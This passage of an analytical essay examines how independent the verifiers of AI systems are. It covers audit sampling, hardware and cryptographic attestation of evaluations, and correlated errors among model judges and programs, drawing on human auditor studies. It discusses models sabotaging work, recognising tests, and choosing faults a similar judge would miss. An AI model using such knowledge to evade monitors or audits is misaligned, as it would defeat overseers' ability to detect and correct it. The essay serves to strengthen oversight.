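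The auditee can also choose what the auditor sees. Suppose an unsafe model leaves signs of sabotage in 2% of its transcripts, and an auditor who never misses a sign reads 100 of them and passes the system if it finds none. If the sample is random, an unsafe model passes about 13% of the time, and a pass raises confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 96.8%. Now suppose the developer first removes the transcripts that its own monitoring software flagged, perhaps because it regards them as spoiled runs. If the software catches 90% of the signs, an unsafe model passes about 82% of the time, and a pass raises confidence only to about 83%. A pass from this auditor, who is honest and misses nothing in the transcripts provided, is therefore less informative than one from the biased auditor above.

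Hiring a second auditor and publishing both verdicts won't necessarily help either. Menon argues in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that evidence from different materials, assumptions or theories is not always independent enough to strengthen support for a conclusion. As an extreme case, suppose both auditors are honest, but every unsafe system that passes the first audit also passes the second, for example because the model recognises both tests, while the auditors' false alarms on safe systems are unrelated. One pass raises confidence that the system is safe to 97.4%, and the second lowers it slightly, to 97.3%. With independent errors, two passes would raise it to 99.7%.

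### Can anyone recheck it, or did nobody have a stake?

These calculations assume that readers have only the auditor's habits to go on. People who think evidence is objective whenever others can recheck it would reject that assumption. Karl Popper, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that scientific statements are objective because different people can test them. On this view, a developer's test result is as good as anyone's if it comes with everything needed to repeat the test.

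There are good reasons to judge evidence by whether others can check it rather than by whether the verifier is disinterested. The developer's staff usually know the model best, and nearly everyone else with detailed knowledge of it is a contractor, a partner or a rival, so a rule against interested witnesses would exclude most of the people worth hearing. Disinterest is also hard to establish, since people often don't notice what influences them, but anyone can check whether a published test gives the published result. Disinterested auditors also make honest mistakes, which may never be found if nobody else can see the evidence.

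Rechecking can even cancel the effect of an auditor's stake. The auditor in the earlier example passes half of all unsafe systems. If other people's checks expose four in five of those wrong passes and overturn no correct ones, only 10% of unsafe systems keep their pass. A surviving pass is then exactly as strong evidence of safety as one from the honest auditor.

According to the historian Theodore Porter, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, government officials adopted strict numerical procedures when they lacked the standing to have their expert judgment accepted. AI developers may be in the same position, since the public has few reasons to accept their word about safety.

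The opposing view is that when evidence cannot be rechecked, it counts as objective only if its producer has no stake in the result. Readers of a confidential audit can judge it by little except how that kind of auditor tends to behave, which the likelihood ratio measures. Even people with full access cannot reproduce some evidence. For example, an incident happens once, and the developer may have retrained the model by the time someone tries to reproduce it.

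Defenders of this view can also argue that rechecking is weaker than it looks. Often nobody rechecks evidence that could be rechecked, because the work is expensive and brings little credit. Repeating a test also repeats its designer's choices, so a sabotage test that cannot detect sabotage could give the same reassuring score a hundred times. The sociologist Harry Collins described a related problem in physics, which he called the "experimenter's regress". Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but for a new phenomenon they may need the instrument to learn what the correct results are.

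The two sides mostly agree about public benchmarks, which anyone can rerun, and secret files, which no outsider can check. They disagree about evidence that only a few people can recheck, such as logs that a second firm may read under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer picks that firm, the second view seems right, because the developer can look for a favorable rechecker just as it can look for a favorable auditor. If a regulator can send anyone it likes to recheck the evidence, it matters much less who ran the original test.

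### Making a developer's own result checkable

Computer scientists are trying to let anyone check some confidential results. Their methods let a developer that tests its own model prove which test it ran, on which model, and with what score, without revealing the model.

The first method is cryptographic. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed a version that works roughly as follows:

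1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, a short string of characters computed from its parameters. Changing the model would produce a different string.
2. It runs the model on the test inputs and converts the computation into a large set of equations.
3. It generates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the equations hold for the committed model and the stated score but reveals nothing else about the parameters.
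4. Anyone can check the proof with far less computing than it took to make.

The drawback is that making the proof takes a lot of computation. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports generating a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. This is much faster than earlier systems, but current models are far larger, and a sabotage test can involve thousands of long tasks.

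Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there, which can include the model and the test, and signs it with a secret key. A reader who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature and know what ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The design also hides the model's parameters from the auditor and the test questions from the developer.

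The reader must then trust the chip instead of the developer, and the chip may not be secure. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) connected a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor and extracted signing keys from Intel chips, which let them forge the signatures. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is a serious obstacle for an outside attacker, but an AI developer has that access when it tests a model in its own data centre.

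Even a perfect proof covers only the computation. It cannot certify that:

- the test was the right one, or that the model did not recognise it as a test;
- a model judge that graded the answers graded them correctly;
- the developer did not run twenty tests and publish the best result;
- customers receive the same model, unless the developer also attests to the version it serves;
- the company's incident reports and decision logs are complete.

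In Douglas's terms, these tools provide strong procedural objectivity but little objectivity of other kinds. They are useful because they make it hard for a developer to misreport a score, but they don't stop a developer from choosing a weak test and proving that its model passed.

### Audits as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor, described a similar problem in ordinary audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditing had spread through British public life faster than evidence that it worked. Auditors often could not examine an organisation's work directly, so they examined its internal controls, and organisations responded by producing the records that auditors wanted to see. The audit could then become a ritual that reassured everybody but revealed little about the work. When something went wrong, the usual response was to call for more auditing.

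Suppose an auditor goes through the same process at an AI developer, checking that the company has a policy on sabotage testing, that a manager signed off each test, and that the records are complete. This evidence is verifiable, and another auditor would reach the same conclusion, but nobody has asked whether the tests can detect sabotage. ISO's guidelines carry this risk because they cover management systems (an organisation's policies, objectives and processes) rather than the quality of any particular test.

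Checking controls can be useful despite Power's objection. No auditor can repeat all of a large company's tests, and a missing signature may reveal that someone skipped one. The objection is also hard to test, since a reassuring audit of a safe company looks much like a ritual. Bayes' rule suggests asking how often an unsafe system would have passed. If unsafe systems pass 95% of the time, as safe ones do, a pass leaves the reader's confidence that the system is safe at 80%, however independent the auditor and however thorough the paperwork.

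### Five conditions

Few verifiers will meet all of the following conditions. When a verifier falls short on one, the others matter more, so a verifier with a stake in the outcome needs a procedure that other people can repeat, and one whose evidence must stay secret needs to have no stake in the outcome.

- No stake: the verifier gains nothing from one verdict rather than another, whether in fees, future contracts or continued access.
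- Own choice of method and sample: the verifier decides what to test and how, and draws its own transcripts and records.
- A traceable and repeatable procedure: another competent person could follow each conclusion back to the evidence, and could repeat the tests.
- Freedom to publish: the verifier can disclose a failure, and the fact that an audit took place, without the auditee's approval.
- Disclosed limits: the verifier reports what it could not examine, what its methods are likely to miss, and where it and the auditee still disagree.

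## Experiments on separately built programs and model judges

Engineers were testing whether separate work leads to independent errors long before AI models were used to check each other. They were studying N-version programming, the method Eckhardt and Lee modelled, in which several teams each write a version of the same program. By the mid-1980s Airbus ran two separately written programs side by side to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and Swedish State Railways did something similar for signals around Gothenburg. The case for the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

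### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

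The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, calculates from the individual failure rates that independent programs would have failed together about 127 times.

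Chance does not plausibly explain the difference. If the programs failed independently, the number of joint failures in a million inputs would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected one, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first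 failed on every input where the second did.

Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Every shared fault in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so the distance between the institutions did not prevent programmers from making the same mistakes.

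### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who helped invent N-version programming, attacked the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their critics at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, but it is one side's account.

The critics argued that the students had not really done N-version programming, because they had no prescribed method, the program was small, and there was too little testing. In their own experiment at UCLA, the critics had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

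Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. Many of the joint failures in their experiment happened when the same unusual input triggered seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. UCLA had published no failure rates for its six programs, so nobody could tell whether they failed independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs in more detail.

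The same distinction applies to audits. A safety team and an outside firm might miss the same sabotaged transcript for unrelated reasons, the team because it misread the code and the firm because it skipped the long transcripts.

The critics also thought better testing would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson with eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same special cases as people who write programs.

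The best answer to the critics was a larger experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes the experiment, and Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were both co-authors. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the experiment's results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently.

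Neither experiment showed that redundancy was useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that it was. In their experiment, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote among three programs failed about 40 times. That is a large improvement, but the programs' failure rates imply that the vote would have failed only about once if the programs had failed independently. Whether 40 failures in a million is good enough depends on the use. US regulators' standard for critical systems on airliners amounted in practice to no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level.

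### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 23 AI models running in five coding agents (software that lets a model write, run and correct code). They asked each model for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests.

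More than half of the admitted programs (27) then ran on a million inputs without failing. The others tended to fail on the same inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

One mistake accounted for most of this. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points are nearly in line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

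Changing the agent usually meant changing the company, so these results are direct evidence on whether different developers' systems make different errors. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. Using different agents helped, but in more than half of those pairs, neither program gave any protection against the other's failures.

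Voting helped in this experiment too:

| Experiment | Failures per million, one program | Majority of three | Majority of three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | About 700 | About 40 | About 1 |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | About 6,000 | About 200 | At most about 110 |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | Less than 1 |

The last column is an estimate from the published failure rates. The gains in the first and third rows are also less impressive than they look, because in both experiments a single bad program produced more than half of all the failures, and two sound programs can always outvote a bad one. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one verifier makes. It does not correct the circle mistake when two of the three voters have made it, and the worst trios in the 2026 experiment still failed 419 times.

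### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors on a much larger scale. They used two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. They drew 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard hosted by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford University's HELM.

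For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Counting agreement on all questions would have been misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if their mistakes have nothing in common.

HELM questions have three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, so the chance rate is lower, at 12.7%, but the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

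Did the matches come mostly from models with the same developer? Kim and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement while the other features stay the same:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added if they share a company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if they share a base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
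| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

(The 39.8% also assumes different architectures, and the last row combines three of the regression's coefficients.)

On HELM, then, replacing one company's model with another company's equally accurate model would lower agreement on errors only from about 62% to 60%. On Hugging Face, changing both company and architecture would lower it more, from 54% to about 40%, but most of the agreement would remain.

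On HELM, a model's accuracy made more difference than its company to how much it shared other models' mistakes. If this pattern holds, the strongest models are the most likely to share each other's mistakes, yet an auditor who wants a second opinion will naturally pick the strongest model available from another company.

Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,100 of HELM's questions (22%), and they chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87% agreement). Two Meta models, one built on a close relative of the other, matched less often, at 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models. The figures do not show whether the two had a common ancestor, shared training data or some other link, but coincidence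 is an implausible explanation. Checking one model against the other on these questions would have revealed almost nothing.

Adding many more models did not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of the applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so error may not explain the whole gap, but the firms' choices were clearly not independent.

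### What can look like a shared error

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues did not compare models with people, so their results show that models' errors are correlated but not that they are more correlated than people's.

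Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate the problem further. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two strong models answer all 30 correctly. Those answers are counted as 30 shared errors. The models also both get 50 other questions wrong, and by chance they choose the same wrong answer on 17 of them. Their measured agreement is 47 out of 80, or 59%, although their real errors match no more often than chance would produce.

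The same faulty key inflates measured agreement less for weak models. Two models that are both truly wrong on 400 questions would give the same wrong answer on about 133 by chance, and adding all 30 false errors would raise their measured agreement to only 38%. Faulty keys could therefore produce some of the apparent trend towards more shared errors among more accurate models. They could explain the Google and Writer pair only if the key was wrong on a fifth of the questions.

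Errors in human ratings can cause the same problem. In a third test, Kim and colleagues rated job applicants themselves, compared 20 models' ratings with their own, and found that the models' errors were strongly correlated. But if a human rater scored an applicant too high, every model that rated the applicant correctly would appear to make the same error.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* compared programs from twelve models on 224 contest problems, using test suites that the researchers had checked against human-written solutions. Unlike in the study discussed above, stronger models overlapped less with other models in the tests they failed, though several programs from one strong model still tended to fail together. The study above looked at which wrong answer a model chose, while this one looked at which tests its program failed. It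 is too early to say that better models always make more similar mistakes.

These tests also differ from an audit. A judge looking for sabotage in a long transcript has no list of options to choose from, and it may miss the sabotage through careless reading as well as through a mistaken belief. The models in Kim and colleagues' study are also old by now. The newest in the hiring test included Llama 3.3 and an October 2024 version of Claude.

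### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

Shared errors do particular damage when one model grades another. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and it uses its own answers as the key to grade a weaker model that gets 60 right:

- Both are right on 55 questions, and the weaker model gets the marks it deserves.
- The weaker model is right and the judge is wrong on 5, so the model loses 5 marks.
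- Both are wrong on 15, and the model gets a mark whenever it made the same mistake as the judge.
- Only the judge is right on the other 25, and the model gets nothing.

If the two match on a third of the questions that both got wrong, the weaker model gains 5 undeserved marks. These cancel the 5 it lost, so it gets the correct score of 60. If they match on 60% of those questions, as the average pair did on HELM, the weaker model gains 9 marks and scores 64.

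A model stronger than the judge gets a score that is too low. Suppose it gets 90 questions right, including 12 that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those 12 as wrong. At the same 60% rate, it marks as right about 5 of the 8 questions that both got wrong, so the model scores about 83. The real gap between the two models is 30 points, but the judge's scores show a gap of 19.

Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge on HELM. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Some also overrated their own company's models more than other companies' models.

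### Judges that favour their relatives

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had already reported a narrower form of this bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that models could recognise text they had written and preferred it. Many researchers responded by using a different model for grading.

A judge may give its own work high marks because the work is good rather than because the judge is biased. Suppose a judge prefers its own answer to a rival's 70% of the time. If human graders also prefer that answer 65% of the time, only the remaining 5 percentage points are evidence of favouritism. A study without this comparison will tend to find the most favouritism in the best models.

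Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a judge can favour related models without recognising them. An answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so it has no writing style to recognise. The judge gives related models extra marks because they make the same mistakes as it does. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer would not remove this bias.

Goel and colleagues studied the effect across a range of models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which Kim and colleagues describe as parallel work. Their measure of similarity adjusts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gave to every option, so a model that split its probability between B and C is rated more similar to one that chose C than a model that put all its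 probability on B. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models similar to themselves and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The first finding extends self-preference beyond a single model or company. The second agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, although both studies depend on answer keys.

Favouritism can also come from training data, because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. In 2025 researchers coined the term "preference leakage" for cases in which a judge favours a model because that model was trained on output from the judge or a related model. This can happen even when the judge and the model it grades belong to different companies.

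Judges from different companies can have related training. Perplexity, an AI search company, made a judge called the Decider by further training an open model named Qwen3.8-27B. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the Decider's training code used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label artificial examples, and Perplexity does not disclose how many of these examples it used. If an auditor paired the Decider with an OpenAI judge, the two would have different owners but might not have learned their standards separately. Nobody has shown that the Decider favours OpenAI's models, but an auditor could not rule it out from the company names.

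### Two kinds of judge with the same mistakes

If models that work alike make similar mistakes, a judge that works differently might make different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a study from September 2026 with additions in October, tested this idea on the Decider and Jev, a similar product from TypeSafe. Both are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The study compared them with three fast, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. All five graded the same essays, chemistry answers and chatbot conversations, which people had already graded.

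The researchers took Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, 12 from each of seven sets of material, and found that the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. Some agreement was likely anyway, because two harsh graders will often agree. To estimate how much, the researchers checked how often each language model gave that verdict on other items with the same question and the same correct answer. By this estimate, independent errors would have produced a rate of 50.3%. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

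These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In six of the sets, several people had graded each item, and they had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. In such cases, a verdict that differs from the majority's may be reasonable, and several judges could share it without any of them being mistaken. When the researchers counted all of Jev's errors, not just the most confident ones, the language models still repeated more of them than expected in every set, by 9 to 34 percentage points.

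The part of the study closest to a safety question used health conversations, in which judges decided whether a chatbot's reply met agreed standards of behaviour. On these conversations, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. A second judge would have caught more than half of these errors, but fewer than an auditor might hope for from a separately designed judge.

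The study mentioned earlier that found little overlap between leading judges' errors is more encouraging, and it tested them on the work of AI agents. But none of these experiments asked judges to find deliberate sabotage. Sabotage could be harder to find than an honest mistake, because a model could choose a fault that it would overlook itself, and a judge with similar blind spots would then overlook it too.

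### Which remedies helped

Mixing models is the simplest remedy. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* measured its value by having groups of five programs vote. Across all groups, voting raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The study then compared groups whose programs had something in common with groups that varied it:

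| Feature | Share of the possible gain when all five programs shared it | Share when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instructions | 42% | 44% |

Using different models nearly doubled the benefit of voting, while rewording the instructions made almost no difference. An auditor who gives one model five differently worded prompts should not count the answers as five independent checks.

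However, groups of five programs from a single model solved 94% of problems, compared with 91% for mixed groups, probably because strong models supplied more of the programs good enough to enter the single-model groups. Voting helps a mixed group more, but the group may still do worse than a single-model group of better programs.

Panels of judges helped less than groups of programs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, no panel's median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member. The study cites earlier work by Verga and colleagues (2024) in which panels of small judges from different vendors reduced bias. The two results are compatible, since a panel may dilute one judge's bias towards its own vendor without catching errors that all its members share.

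A cheaper arrangement is a cascade, in which one judge grades everything and passes only the cases it is unsure about to a second judge. A cascade can beat the second judge alone only if the first is sometimes confident and right where the second would be wrong. Such cases were rare for Jev. Its cascades with the three fast models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing the results. Cascades did save money, often more than half the cost of using the best language model.

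When the researchers replaced the three fast models with more expensive ones from the same companies, the new judges still repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors.

The one exception was a set of essays by people learning English. The Decider matched the human grade on about half of them, while the fast language models matched it on 14% to 30%. The language models did not repeat the Decider's confident errors more often than expected, and a cascade that began with the Decider beat its second judge by 17.4 points. The researchers could not explain why. The result shows that a judge with a real advantage over the others can add a lot, but an auditor could not have predicted from the Decider's design or owner that it would have this advantage on these essays and not on the chatbot conversations.

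Calibrating a judge against human labels can correct its overall score, but it does not show which answers the judge got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking a judge against known answers separately for each model it grades, though they did not test how much this helps. In the earlier example, an auditor who learned that the judge overrated the weaker model by 4 points could correct its score from 64 to 60, but would still not know which nine wrong answers the judge had marked as right. Similarly, a calibrated judge could help an auditor estimate how often a model sabotages its work, but an auditor who used it to find the sabotaged transcripts would still miss the same ones.

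Auditors might do better to choose judges by comparing their errors directly. On the contest problems, the overlap between two models' failures varied widely from pair to pair. On a scale where zero is the overlap expected by chance, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 scored 2.40. The models in each pair come from different companies, so an auditor who looked only at ownership would have rated the two pairs as equally independent.

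## Experiments on people who judge for a paying client

Unlike the programs and AI models in the previous experiments, human verifiers often have a client to please. Many auditors work under an arrangement known as auditee-pays, in which the audited company chooses and pays them. The earlier example of an auditor who passes half of all unsafe systems to keep a client used an invented figure, but researchers have measured the effect in several professions by changing who hires the verifier.

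### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The largest of these experiments took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system that the state's High Court set up in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator an audit every year. For most of them, a private audit firm visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler gases. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

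The formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

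Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of the plants. The final sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the experiment ran for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | From the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
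| Repeat measurements | None expected | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the usual system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups:

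| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The table also implies that auditors under the usual system passed at least 65% of the readings that were actually over the limit, a higher share than the invented auditor passed. The same calculation gives 14% for the reformed system.

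The plants probably did not cause most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat measurements by running their filters harder on audit days. Plants knew when the auditors were coming under both systems, but the gap was much smaller under the reformed one. The auditors' figures also looked invented. Under the usual system, 73% of their readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

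Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When working under the reformed system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. This suggests that the usual system caused the false reports, and that the regulator did not need to find more honest firms to reduce them.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the other plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% are capped. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits with accurate audits changing what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator seldom threatened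 to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but it did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment measured the combined effect of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements. It cannot show which of them had the largest effect, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Separating their effects would have required a group of plants for each part, and Duflo and colleagues did not have enough plants.

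The accuracy bonus began in the second year, and reported pollution in the reformed group then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the usual system became more accurate after a surprise repeat visit to one of their clients.

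Duflo and colleagues doubt that any of the parts would have worked well alone. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without doing better work. Checks do less good if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Funding AI auditors from a central pool is therefore unlikely to produce the same results on its own.

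### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

A pollution reading is a number from an instrument, so an auditor who reports a different number is probably lying or guessing. Verifiers of AI systems often have to make a judgment instead, for example about whether a fault in a program looks deliberate. This is closer to what experts do when they assess criminal offenders for the courts.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a magazine article based partly on interviews with the researchers, describes how they did it. The experts first attended free training on two standard scoring systems.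 Three weeks later they met a lawyer who said he was working on a large case, talked to them for 15 minutes about his side's position, and left. Only four of the 108 guessed that the case was not real.

The first scoring system, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), gives an offender up to 40 points for traits such as lack of remorse. On all three main files, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. According to Pacific Standard, two experts scoring the same person in research settings come within two points of each other 92% of the time.

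The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the employer made no difference. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal, and UVA Health, the medical centre of Murrie's university, noted that not every expert showed bias.

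The second system, the Static-99R, estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend and relies more on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. The effect was smaller with this test. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes the difference to the test being more structured, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

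Studies of real trials had already found that experts tend to favour the side that hired them. But lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way, and those studies could not separate this from the effect of being hired. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the experts to sides, so lawyers' choices could not explain the gap. In real cases, both effects may operate. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* examines prior bias. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluator could benefit from both effects, first by picking a sympathetic firm and then from the firm's loyalty to its client.

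### Valuing a company for one side

The forensic experiment does not show whether the experts believed their own scores. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to address this question by paying people for accurate private judgments.

In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same report on a company that the buyer might acquire. The agents first advised their own side on what the company was worth. Each agent then gave the researchers a private estimate, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

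If the agents had been exaggerating on purpose to help their side, they should have dropped the exaggeration at this point, since it could only cost them money. They did not. A second experiment with another 112 people gave a similar result:

| Average private estimate | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (different kinds of pay) | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million |
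| Second experiment (different relationships) | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $5.2 million |

The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, the seller's agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and the buyer's agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Those effects add up to about $1 million, but the actual gap between the two sides was nearly $8 million. The agents were also overconfident. In the second experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

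The first experiment also varied how the agents were paid. Some got a flat $9, some got a share of their side's gains, and some hoped their client would give them more business afterwards. The private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups, and even agents on a flat fee gave estimates that favoured their own side. The second experiment paid every agent a flat fee and varied their contact with the client. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with the client first. The amount of contact made no significant difference either, although agents who never met their client were somewhat less biased.

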